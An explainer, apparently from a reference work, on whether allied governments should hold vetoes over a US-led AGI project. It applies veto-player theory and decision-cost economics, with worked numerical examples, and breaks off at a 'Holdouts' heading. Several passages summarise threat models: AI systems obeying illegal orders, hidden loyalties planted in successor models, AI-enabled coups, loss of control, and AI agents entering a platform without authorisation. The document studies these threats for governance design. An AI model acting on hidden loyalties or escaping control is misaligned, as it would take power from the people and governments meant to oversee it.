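# Foreign vetoes over AGI decisions: veto-player theory and the cost of gridlock

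## What a foreign veto over an AGI project would be

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a foreign veto is the power of one or more allied governments to block a decision of a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). No government holds such a power today, because no such project exists. Some proposals for a joint project would create one to prevent anyone in the United States from abusing the finished system. The veto would slow decisions, and one that safety requires within hours might have to wait for several foreign governments.

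### Terms

AGI means AI that matches people at nearly all economically useful cognitive work. A system that could draft a contract, design a computer chip and plan a clinical trial as well as professionals do would come close to qualifying, but a program that only plays chess would not. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, but in a White House statement "super intelligence" can mean an ordinary chatbot. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

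An AGI project is an organised effort to build AGI, run or overseen by governments. A company's own research programme does not count, however large. A project would count if governments set up a treaty organisation, hired the same company to train the model, and kept the main decisions for a board of their representatives.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a plan, which he calls work in progress, for such a project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold a majority of the votes, enough to settle everyday matters, but major decisions, such as deploying a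 model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

MacAskill's definition of AGI is stricter than the one above. It requires a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A project could face dangerous choices well before it built such a system, for instance about a model that excelled at breaking into computers and little else.

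A veto is a power to stop a decision without a matching power to make one. A commercial example is the golden share, a single special share that lets a government block certain company decisions however the other shareholders vote. Kim's newspaper column *Why we need a TVA for AI* (the TVA is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power utility) mentions advocates who want governments to hold golden shares in AI companies for cases where public safety is under threat.

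Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects, so every member holds a veto. If nine governments sat on a project's board under such a rule and eight wanted to deploy a model, the ninth could stop them by objecting, but not by staying silent.

Under weighted voting, some members' votes count for more than others', usually based on money or population. Decisions may need a simple majority or a qualified majority, which is a threshold above one half, and some rules also require a minimum number of members. Suppose three countries hold 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the votes. With a simple majority, the largest country decides alone. If the threshold is 70 per cent, it needs the support of either smaller country, so those two can block it only by acting together. At 80 per cent, the country with 25 per cent also has a veto, because the other two hold only 75 per cent between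 them, while the country with 15 per cent still has none. Weights and thresholds can therefore create a foreign veto even if the treaty never mentions one.

A default is the outcome that a project's rules prescribe when its members do not agree. The trade truce between the United States and China, for example, runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and lapses if the two governments agree on nothing further. Under MacAskill's plan, the default is that a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, without which nobody can run it) stay locked. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. He proposes this only if engineers can build it.

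The choice of default can reverse the effect of a veto. If training continues until the board votes to stop it, a government that blocks the vote keeps the training going. If training stops on a set date until the board votes to resume, blocking the vote keeps it stopped.

### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and the US government has so far asked for their cooperation instead of taking charge. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for government examination of new models before release, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment,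 have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. None of it is legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes, though the signatories left room for later laws. According to the text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

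On 3 December 2026 White House officials met the signatories again and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and that they will aim for a first board review by the end of January too. There is still no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Some pressure comes through existing law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation that the Federal Trade Commission has opened into possibly unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. But the accord gives Washington no power to block a model, so it contains no American veto that an ally could ask to share.

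Even a purely American government project is still only being debated in opinion pieces. Ackerman calls for the state to take over the companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), while Adam Thierer argues against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

No joint allied project exists either. The closest is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, in which the United States and nine partners agreed to protect the supply chains behind AI. It covers the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and the safety of ports, power supplies and computer networks, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The partners also agreed to form working groups, and an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands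 and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The nine include Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, which are half of the eight allies on MacAskill's list of founders, but the declaration has a different purpose. The Kyoto Vision, which the United States and 16 other countries endorsed in October, concerns AI as a tool for scientific research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).

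Allied governments have mostly pursued shared standards. Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands joined a France-led declaration on early warnings of serious AI incidents, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes as non-binding. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a safety pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report that enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relays. The allies also have no effort of their own comparable to the American one. Eight European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, promised in December to carry out joint AI projects, as enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reports. But the leading American companies still have far more money and computing power than their foreign competitors, and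 Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias* makes the same point about the middle powers generally. If these governments want a say over AGI, they will probably have to get it within an American project.

Washington shows little sign of offering a foreign veto over an AGI project. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) quotes Trump telling the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". He was talking about regulation, which is different from a project with chosen allies, but letting a foreign government block American decisions would be a larger concession than most regulation.

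### Why some want allied vetoes

The case for a foreign veto begins with a fear about who would control advanced AI. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can limit what he does by refusing to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit, even in established democracies. In one of its scenarios, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In another scenario, the head of a company tells his AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which pass it on to their successors and eventually to systems that armed forces use. A few people might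 also keep exclusive access to the best AI for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

These are scenarios, and they assume AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. The same work puts the risk of a coup significantly higher where a single project develops all frontier AI, and it advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. This is one argument against a joint project, since a government that gathered AGI development into one project would create part of the danger that the vetoes are meant to contain.

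One argument for a foreign check is that if several governments have real control over an AGI project and one of them turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes this argument, starting from the possibility that AI will speed up its own improvement so much that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. A company offers less protection, because its chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. The note describes its conclusions as weakly held. A further reason, inferred here rather than taken from the note, is that a president can dismiss many of the officials who are supposed to restrain him, but not a foreign government such as Japan's.

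A veto over a government project would restrain a company's chief executive only if the company worked for that project. MacAskill would have the project's members ban frontier training outside it, but he gives other reasons for wanting a monopoly, including that it would allow time to slow development down and make the weights easier to secure. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* warns that the present race could end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, but instead of vetoes it recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up.

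The objection is that urgent decisions would have to wait for foreign governments. MacAskill concedes much of this. He expects a multinational project to be more bureaucratic than one the United States ran alone, which could let competitors get ahead or lead to mistakes bad enough for humans to lose control of the AI. He also thinks that more participants could make secrets harder to keep. Delays would matter more if AI thinks quickly, and *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that a future system could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. At that rate, every running copy could do ten months to ten years of thinking during a ten-day consultation among allies.

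MacAskill proposes giving the allies influence over a few decisions and leaving the daily running of the project to the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as the core of the plan. Much depends on which decisions the allies can influence.

### Four kinds of decision

A decision to proceed lets the project do something new, such as beginning a training run, deploying a model, or releasing its weights. A veto of that decision keeps things as they are. The stakes vary because a project can withdraw a deployed model but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

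Halting means stopping a training run or taking a model out of use. If halting requires the allies' consent, a veto keeps the system running, which is the opposite of what most advocates of vetoes want. The rules could instead let members halt the project without a vote. MacAskill's plan partly does this by giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, to guard against an American attempt to seize full control once AGI exists.

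Responding to an emergency, such as a theft of weights or a system out of control, means acting within hours or days. In July 2026, for example, a large number of AI agents entered the open-source platform Hugging Face without authorisation, according to Baker Botts. The project may need to halt, but it may equally need to do something new, such as quickly deploy a defensive model. Governments have been slow to prepare even for simpler tasks. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but VOA reported that it was still not in operation in mid-November. Allies might do better than these two rivals, but the channel was only for warnings and involved no joint decisions.

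A decision to change the project's rules alters who belongs, how votes count, or whose instructions the AI follows. A would-be autocrat inside the project would gain most from such a change. MacAskill wants limits on the document that sets out the AI's intended behaviour, so that the AI cannot be loyal to any single country or person. He counts those limits and amendments to the treaty among the major decisions. His draft treaty makes some revision unavoidable because it is interim, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

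No AGI project has ever operated under a foreign veto, and researchers do not appear to have applied veto-player theory, the part of political science that studies powers to block decisions, directly to AGI. The available evidence comes from other cases, including the UN Security Council, NATO, the European Union and the wartime agreements on the atomic bomb, so any conclusions about AGI are inferences. Would foreign vetoes stop a small group from abusing AGI, or would they mainly delay decisions that must be made quickly for safety?

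## What veto-player theory says

Veto-player theory examines how much harder a decision becomes when one more party has to agree to it. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed it to compare how easily countries with very different constitutions can change their policies. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary for a change of the status quo, which is whatever stays in force if nobody reaches a decision. Some veto players get their position from a constitution, like the US president, House of Representatives and Senate, and others get it from politics, like the parties in a coalition government.

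In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) turned this into a general theory. He counts one veto player in Britain, the governing party, and several in the United States and Italy. He therefore expects policy to be hard to change in both the United States and Italy, even though the United States has a presidential system with two parties and Italy has a parliamentary system with many.

Most of this work concerns laws within one country, but the definition also fits governments that decide together. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) treats each European Union member state as a veto player in the years when the Council of Ministers had to decide unanimously. *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS* (Tsebelis 2005) extends the analysis to conferences where governments negotiated EU treaties. An ally with a veto over another country's AGI project would be a veto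 player in the same sense.

The central concept is the win set, which contains all the outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If it is empty, nothing can change. Tsebelis uses its size to gauge policy stability, his term for how hard it is to depart significantly from the status quo. A small win set means high stability because it allows only small changes. If any change takes effort, the players may not bother with a small one. A large win set is more likely to contain an outcome that meets outside constraints.

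### An example on a line

Suppose the member governments of an AGI project must decide how many gigawatts of data-centre capacity to add for training. The status quo is 0, and a negative number means closing existing capacity. Each government has an ideal point, the outcome it would choose if it decided alone, and always prefers outcomes nearer to that point. The numbers here are invented, but Tsebelis makes the same assumption about distance.

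The United States' ideal point is 8. The status quo, at 0, is 8 away, so the United States prefers anything between 0 and 16 to no change. An ally whose ideal point is 6 prefers anything between 0 and 12. The table shows what happens as this ally and three others receive vetoes, one after another.

| Governments that must agree, by ideal point | Win set | Unanimity core | What the US obtains if it makes the proposal |
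|---|---|---|---|
| US at 8 | 0 to 16 | 8 | 8 |
| US at 8, ally at 6 | 0 to 12 | 6 to 8 | 8 |
| The same and an ally at 3 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 8 | 6 |
| The same and an ally at 7 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 8 | 6 |
| The same and an ally at -1 | empty | -1 to 8 | 0 (no change) |

The unanimity core is the set of outcomes that the governments would never all agree to leave. On a line, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, since any move away from a point in that range takes at least one government further from what it wants. The last column assumes that the United States makes a single proposal, which the others can only accept or reject, and that indifferent governments accept.

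The ally at 6 shrinks the win set, but the United States still gets the 8 it wants. This ally would like less capacity, but it accepts 8 because 8 is only 2 away from its ideal point and no change is 6 away. The ally at 3 would refuse 8 because 8 is 5 away from its ideal point and no change is only 3 away. The most it will accept is 6, so the United States proposes 6.

If every government wants some increase and the most reluctant one has its ideal point at *m*, the win set runs from 0 to 2*m*, and the United States obtains either 8 or 2*m*, whichever is smaller. Allies at 4 or above therefore don't prevent the United States from obtaining 8, even if there are twenty of them. A single ally below 4 limits the increase to less than 8, and a single ally below 0 can stop it altogether.

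Giving the ally at 7 a veto changes nothing, because the existing veto players already block everything it would block. This is called absorption. The ally at 7 is between the ally at 3 and the United States, so any policy they both prefer to the status quo is also better for it. The ally at 6 became redundant in the same way once the ally at 3 had a veto.

Absorption also works when the players decide several issues at once, and Tsebelis gives a short proof. Suppose every existing player prefers some outcome X to the status quo and a newcomer does not. Everyone on X's side of a boundary halfway between X and the status quo is closer to X, so the existing players are all on that side and the newcomer is on the other. The newcomer's ideal point therefore cannot lie in the area enclosed by the existing players' ideal points. This means a newcomer inside that area can never block anything the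 others have agreed on.

Counting the allies with vetoes can therefore be misleading, because many of them may add no further constraint. Absorption can also vary by issue. In Tsebelis's example, social democrats and Christian democrats who govern together may agree about pensions but not about religious education. In an AGI project, an ally might hold a middle position on computing power but be the most reluctant to release a model's weights.

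The ally at -1 empties the win set because it wants a cut while all the others want an increase. The core now stretches from -1 to 8 and includes the status quo. The deadlock depends on the status quo as much as on the governments. If an accident destroyed four gigawatts of capacity, the status quo would be -4, and even the most reluctant ally would want to rebuild some of it. That ally would accept anything up to 2, so the United States could obtain 2 instead of nothing. A shock that leaves every member worse off can make agreement possible even if the rules and the members' preferences stay the same.

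### Distance, internal divisions and voting rules

Tsebelis expects policy stability to rise with the number of veto players, the distance between their positions and the internal cohesion of each. The effect of distance depends on where the status quo lies. If the United States is at 8, an ally at 13 is as far away as an ally at 3, but with the status quo at 0 the veto of the ally at 13 makes no difference, because that ally wants more capacity than Washington does. The veto would matter if the project had already added 10, because the United States would want to go back to 8, the ally would want to go on to 13, and each would block the other. Greater distance enlarges the core, so the members are stuck in more situations. Researchers often cannot say where the status quo lies, but they can still use distance to estimate how stable policy will be on average.

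Many veto players with widely differing preferences guarantee high policy stability, but having only one does not guarantee change, since that player may prefer the status quo.

Cohesion matters when the veto player is a group, such as a parliament. A group that votes on several issues by simple majority has no single ideal point, because different majorities prefer different combinations. Tsebelis instead uses a central point and draws a circle around it with a radius of *d* + 2*r*, where *d* is the distance from that point to the status quo and *r*, which is usually small, measures how far the group departs from acting like one person. Everything a majority would accept in place of the status quo lies inside the circle. A more divided group has a larger *r* and more possible majorities, so it accepts more alternatives to the status quo than a united group does.

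Under a qualified majority, divisions have the opposite effect, because the larger number of votes is harder to assemble. A lower threshold can also widen the win set. If the five governments in the example had one vote each and any four could decide, the ally at -1 would lose its veto, the win set would again run from 0 to 6, and the United States would obtain 6. If three votes were enough, the win set would extend to 12 and the United States would obtain 8.

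When a voting rule counts all members, absences can raise the share of those present who must agree. Tsebelis calculates that when a third of the European Parliament's members are away, a rule that requires half of all members in effect requires three quarters of those present. MacAskill's two-thirds rule for founding members would work the same way if absent founders counted as not agreeing. If three of the nine sat out a major decision, each of the other six would have a veto.

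### The power to make the proposal

In the example, the United States is the agenda setter, meaning it makes the proposal that the others accept or reject. If only the United States and the ally at 6 had vetoes and the ally made the proposal, it would propose 6, and the United States would accept. If the ally at 3 held the second veto instead, the result would be 3 if the ally proposed and 6 if the United States did. Tsebelis concludes that the advantage of proposing shrinks as the win set (the outcomes that the veto players would accept over the status quo) shrinks, and that it makes no difference who proposes when the win set is empty.

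He traces the point to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes, the officials who spoke for the common people, had become objects of contempt because they could only protest by veto while others governed. He also applies it to the United States, where he regards Congress as the stronger party in legislation because it writes the bills and the president can mostly only accept or reject them.

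If allies held vetoes over an AGI project, the United States would probably still set the agenda, because it would run the project from day to day. The allies could then block proposals they thought worse than the status quo, but the United States would choose among all the others. An ally that wanted more influence would need the right to make or amend proposals.

### What the tests found

In his best-known test, published in 1999, Tsebelis counted significant labour laws on working time and working conditions in sixteen European countries, using data that the political scientist Herbert Döring and his collaborators had assembled. For each government, he measured the ideological distance among the coalition parties and any president or upper house that had a veto. Governments whose veto players stood further apart passed fewer significant laws. Tsebelis reports that the relationship held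 after he allowed for how long a government lasted and how much it differed from the one before. It was stronger for coalitions that had no more parties than they needed for a majority, where each party could bring down a bill.

The effect was small, however. Ganghof's *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003) points out that the most divided governments passed on average about one labour law fewer than single-party governments. The result also relied heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and is not statistically significant without them. Three of the four had been in office for a very long time and so had longer to pass laws.

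According to Tsebelis, countries with many veto players passed more laws overall but fewer important ones. If AGI projects behaved similarly, a board with many foreign vetoes might look active, settling many minor matters while leaving major ones unchanged.

Other researchers studied economic policy. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger compared how far rich countries cut taxes on businesses and high earners between 1986 and 1990, after a large American tax reform, and found smaller cuts where there was more than one veto player. Robert Franzese found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing budget patterns. Italy, for example, kept running high deficits and Switzerland low ones. Daniel Treisman studied 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s and found that in federal states, which usually have more veto players, inflation tended to stay low in rich countries and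 high in developing ones. Tsebelis regards the results on deficits and inflation as strong support for his theory, because he had predicted only that many veto players would preserve existing conditions, while a rival theory held that they cause high deficits and high inflation everywhere.

These studies support the general direction of the theory, but they cover laws, taxes and budgets that governments had years to change. They are weak evidence about a board that has to respond overnight to the theft of a model.

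### How another veto player can increase change

Research on Eastern Europe found that after the collapse of communism, countries with more veto players often went further with economic reform, which seems to contradict the theory. *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2007) explains this by who makes the proposals. An additional veto player can never enlarge the win set, but if that player also becomes the agenda setter, it may choose a point in the set that is farther from the status quo.

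Suppose the same kind of line now measures how strictly an AGI project protects its models from theft, with 0 as the present level. The United States wants to move to 3 and, deciding alone, would do so. If an ally with an ideal point of 8 instead has a veto and the right to make the proposal, it proposes 6, which the United States accepts because 6 is no worse for it than 0. Adding the veto player has doubled the change. This happens only if everyone wants to move in the same direction and the new veto player both wants to go further and controls the proposal.

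Gehlbach and Malesky tested their argument on 24 postcommunist countries, using yearly scores from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development for eight areas of reform, including prices, trade and privatisation. They modelled the size of each year's change using the number of veto players, the level of reform the year before (*r*) and the product of the two. In simplified form, the effect of one more veto player is *β* + *δr*. The estimated effect was positive in countries that still had an unreformed socialist economy and negative in those that had completed the first reforms. This fits their account, since most politicians agreed at first that the old system had to go but later disagreed about what should follow. The comparison is indirect, however, because the researchers inferred agreement from the stage of reform and did not observe who set the agenda.

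*The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2010) presents a model in which additional veto players can encourage reform by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient version of it. Hellman's *Winners Take All* had described such groups in the postcommunist countries. They profited from the first reforms, then tried to stop the process halfway because further reform would have ended their privileges. In Gehlbach and Malesky's model, additional veto players also make a country less likely to reverse a reform it has completed.

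An AGI project might have similar insiders, such as a contractor that would benefit from weak security rules. The contractor might find it harder to get those rules if it had to win over several governments instead of one. Once strict rules were in force, foreign vetoes would help to keep them there, though they would equally help to keep a bad rule in place. Both points are inferences from economic reform.

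### Criticisms and replies

Ganghof's main complaint is that researchers can nearly always construct a veto-player explanation after the event, by choosing who counted as a veto player and what that player wanted. For example, when a British government with a strong majority softened a pension reform, one scholar saved the theory by splitting the executive into several players.

Tsebelis has rules to prevent this. A researcher counts the bodies whose consent the constitution requires, replaces a parliament with the parties that form its stable majority, and removes every player that the others absorb. Judges usually drop out, he argues, because the politicians who appoint them choose people with similar views. Ganghof's counterexample is German tax policy, where parties and constitutional judges agreed that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. The parties still made exceptions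 for votes and revenue, while the judges needed a position they could defend in law. The court thus became a real veto player although it shared the parties' principles. Allied governments could likewise agree that AGI must be safe and still disagree about whether to deploy a particular model.

Players' preferences are also hard to measure. Tsebelis's labour-law study relied on experts' ratings of parties from left to right, which are a poor guide to a party's view of a particular law. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the ratings and kept the theory, so the test's success is only weak evidence for the theory. He therefore considers the theory a coherent framework but doubts that anyone has properly tested it.

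The study of tax cuts raises a further difficulty. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand cut taxes for high earners, a policy they would normally have opposed. Ganghof argues that the American reform changed their beliefs about what low tax rates would achieve. The same shock could also have brought rival parties within one country closer together, so that the number of parties no longer mattered. Australia's Senate, for example, could have blocked the cuts and did not. Similarly, in an AGI emergency, a government that had opposed a shutdown might support one after seeing what the model had done, and its veto power would then not cause a delay.

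Veto players also differ in how they use their power. Tsebelis assumes that each accepts any proposal that leaves it even slightly better off. But an opposition party may refuse a modest improvement because the government would get the credit. Ganghof describes these differences with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is 1, so the ally at 3 accepts up to 6. With a ratio of 0.6, perhaps because its voters resent following Washington, it would accept no more than 4.8. An ally that depended on American troops might have a ratio of 1.5 and accept 7.5, which is worse for it than no change. A formal veto may therefore offer little protection when the government holding it cannot risk annoying the United States.

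Side payments cause similar trouble. The ally at -1 blocks every increase in capacity, but it might consent in return for a trade deal. It might even pretend to object to get one, which would make it a holdout. Tsebelis accepts that such bargains happen but leaves them out, because allowing them would make almost any outcome acceptable to everyone and systematic analysis impossible. This is a reasonable choice for a theorist, but allies do trade favours across issues. Side payments would make complete deadlock less likely than the example suggests, and a determined American government could also use them to get consent for something the veto was supposed to prevent.

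The example also assumes that the agenda setter knows what the others will accept. If the United States mistook the ally at 3 for an ally at 6, it would propose 8 and the ally would refuse, although both would have preferred anything between 0 and 6 to no change. Charles de Gaulle made a similar mistake in 1969, when he called a referendum and lost. Tsebelis replies that predicting stability requires less information than predicting a particular result. An outside researcher who does not know who will propose what can often still say that large changes are unlikely. The reply is sound, but it does not help a board that has just voted down a proposal and must start again.

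### Time and the value of the status quo

Veto-player theory does not predict how long an agreement will take. A win set contains the changes that are possible, and Tsebelis notes that a possible change may still not happen. He sometimes writes that veto players slow change down, but his model does not include time. Two governments might agree on the same point in the win set after an hour or after a year, and the result in the model would be the same.

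Tsebelis deliberately leaves impatience out. In an earlier book, *Bicameralism*, he and Jeannette Money studied politicians who would rather have a deal today than tomorrow, and found that an upper house without a veto could still influence laws. Britain's House of Lords, for instance, killed some bills by delaying them until an election. In the veto-player framework, as he acknowledges, the House of Lords has no effect. An ally with only a right to be consulted would have none either, even if the consultation took ten days in an emergency. Predictions about delay require other models, in which waiting leaves players worse off.

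The theory also doesn't establish whether stability is good. Tsebelis calls his position agnostic, since whether people want the status quo to be hard to change depends on whether they like it. Stability protects civil rights once a country has established them, but it would also have protected white minority rule in South Africa. He adds that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". When the default is worse than the present situation, the ability to decide becomes more valuable.

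One set of veto players cannot provide both stability and quick decisions, so Tsebelis suggests that a country can use different rules for different matters. The United States, for example, requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree on ordinary laws but leaves monetary policy to an independent agency.

Deadlock also gives judges and officials more freedom, because when veto players disagree, they cannot easily overrule the people who interpret and carry out their earlier decisions. Tsebelis cites Nicos Alivizatos, who found the most active judges in countries with many veto players, and Susanne Lohmann, who found that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament. If the same happened in an AGI project, a board deadlocked by foreign vetoes would leave more power to the managers and engineers who run the models,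 including some the vetoes were supposed to restrain.

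## The case that foreign vetoes would mainly cause delay

The main objection to foreign vetoes is that they would slow decisions, and veto-player theory does not account for time. An AGI project may have to make hard decisions within days, and each government with a veto could add another round of bargaining. The arguments come from writers on AGI who worry about slow government and from economists who have studied why groups take so long to reach agreements that would benefit them.

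### Why speed might matter

In *The Project* (Situational Awareness, 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the time pressure officials could face. He expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028, and he describes a year in which the situation changes every week and officials must act on ambiguous data. In his example, tests give some sign that the next generation of a superintelligent system may be unsafe, so the project considers postponing a training run by three months. Then intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model's weights and is racing ahead. He compares such choices to fighting a war and wants a "sane chain of command" to make them. If eight allies also had to approve, the decision would have to wait for governments that might interpret the intelligence differently or never have seen it.

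However, Aschenbrenner is arguing against control by companies, and he favours an alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and others, partly because it would provide checks and balances on the use of superintelligence. He cites the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against third parties without each other's consent. He does not explain how an ally's consent would fit into a chain of command that may have only a week to act.

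In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes an alternative to a joint government project. One or more companies would develop AGI under their home government's regulation, and people and governments around the world would buy shares. He thinks this suits a world where AGI may arrive soon, because company law and property rights already exist. A project modelled on Intelsat or on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would need a treaty, a great deal of public money and an untested organisation. He is also unsure whether a CERN-like project could keep up with a company or a purely American government project.

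Much of this concerns the time it takes to found a project. Founding happens only once, whereas a veto can delay every later decision. Bostrom's comparison with a military campaign is more relevant, because commanders in the field must use their own judgement when written rules cannot keep up with events. But this comparison is an argument against slow procedures of any kind, including American regulation.

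Bostrom also suggests a foreign check to deter the US government from seizing the company. Several countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. He would set the threshold so that no single foreign country could halt the project but, for example, any two thirds of them could.

MacAskill tentatively favours a joint project despite his worries about bureaucracy. In his plan for Forethought, the United States holds a majority of votes partly so that most decisions can be made faster. All three writers would therefore accept some allied influence, and the argument about speed mainly supports limiting how many decisions need allied consent and how many allies must give it.

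### The cost of each further consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a group's voting rule without knowing which side of later disputes he will be on. He expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm he suffers when others make decisions against his interests. They fall as more members must consent, and reach zero under unanimity because he can then block anything that would harm him. Decision-making costs are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement. They rise as more members must consent, very steeply near unanimity.

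If *K* members must agree, the best *K* is the one that minimises *C*(*K*) + *D*(*K*), where *C* is the external cost and *D* is the decision-making cost. The table shows this for a project with nine member governments, using invented numbers.

| Consents required | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total | Total if bargaining costs three times as much | Total if bad decisions do ten times the harm |
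|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 32 | 204 |
| 6 | 13 | 6 | 19 | 31 | 136 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 35 | 89 |
| 8 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 49 | 55 |
| 9 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 40 |

At first, the best rule requires consent from seven of the nine governments. If delay becomes three times as harmful, as it might in an emergency, the best number falls to six. If bad decisions become ten times as harmful, it rises to nine, which gives every government a veto. AGI could do both at once, and the best number would then be eight, which gives no single government a veto. The result depends entirely on these numbers, and nobody knows the real ones.

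For decisions that could take away people's established rights or property, Buchanan and Tullock think a rational person may insist on near-unanimity and accept the slow bargaining that comes with it. Advocates of foreign vetoes can argue that a seizure of power with AGI belongs in this category.

The cost rises so steeply near unanimity because members become irreplaceable. If five of nine governments must agree and one asks too much, the others can turn to someone else. If all nine must agree, each has a monopoly on its own consent, which the others need. In a companion chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring property owners can block a change in land use. Getting the consent of four fifths is much easier than getting everyone's, because a stubborn owner who refuses compensation may not find enough others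 to block the change.

A qualified majority only helps in this way if other countries' votes can replace a dissenter's. MacAskill gives the United States 52 per cent of the project's equity, on which votes depend, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Together they have 67 per cent, barely above the two thirds that major decisions require. If the threshold counts all the equity, losing almost any founder's vote would leave the United States short unless other countries had joined and voted with it. The two-thirds rule could therefore give several small allies a veto each in the project's early years.

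*Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) offers some direct experimental evidence that vetoes cause delay. Groups of three Oxford students had to divide £20, some by majority vote and others by unanimity. In each round, one randomly chosen student proposed a division, and the money shrank by a tenth if the proposal failed. Individual students were more likely to reject an offer under unanimity, which added to the delay that comes from needing one more person's consent. This contradicts the standard theory, which predicts that the first proposal will pass immediately under either rule.

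*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, with groups of three and seven, in which first proposals failed more often in the larger groups and more often under unanimity. The students had no alliance to protect and little at stake, so we can infer little about governments from the size of the effect. But the experiments isolate the voting rule from other reasons why international organisations may be slow.

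Unanimity also had a benefit in Miller and Vanberg's first experiment, where it led to more equal shares and gave everyone something. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* distinguishes unjustified delay from unjustified agreement, which means settling now when the gains from waiting are large enough to justify it. It cites earlier theoretical work showing that majority rule is prone to unjustified agreement. In an AGI project, a majority might deploy a model when another month of testing would have shown it to be unsafe.

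Buchanan and Tullock argue that similar members reach agreement more easily because they understand one another better and have less reason to be stubborn. This favours a project among democracies that already share intelligence. However, such a group can also do without a veto more safely, since its members have less to fear from one another's decisions.

### Holdouts

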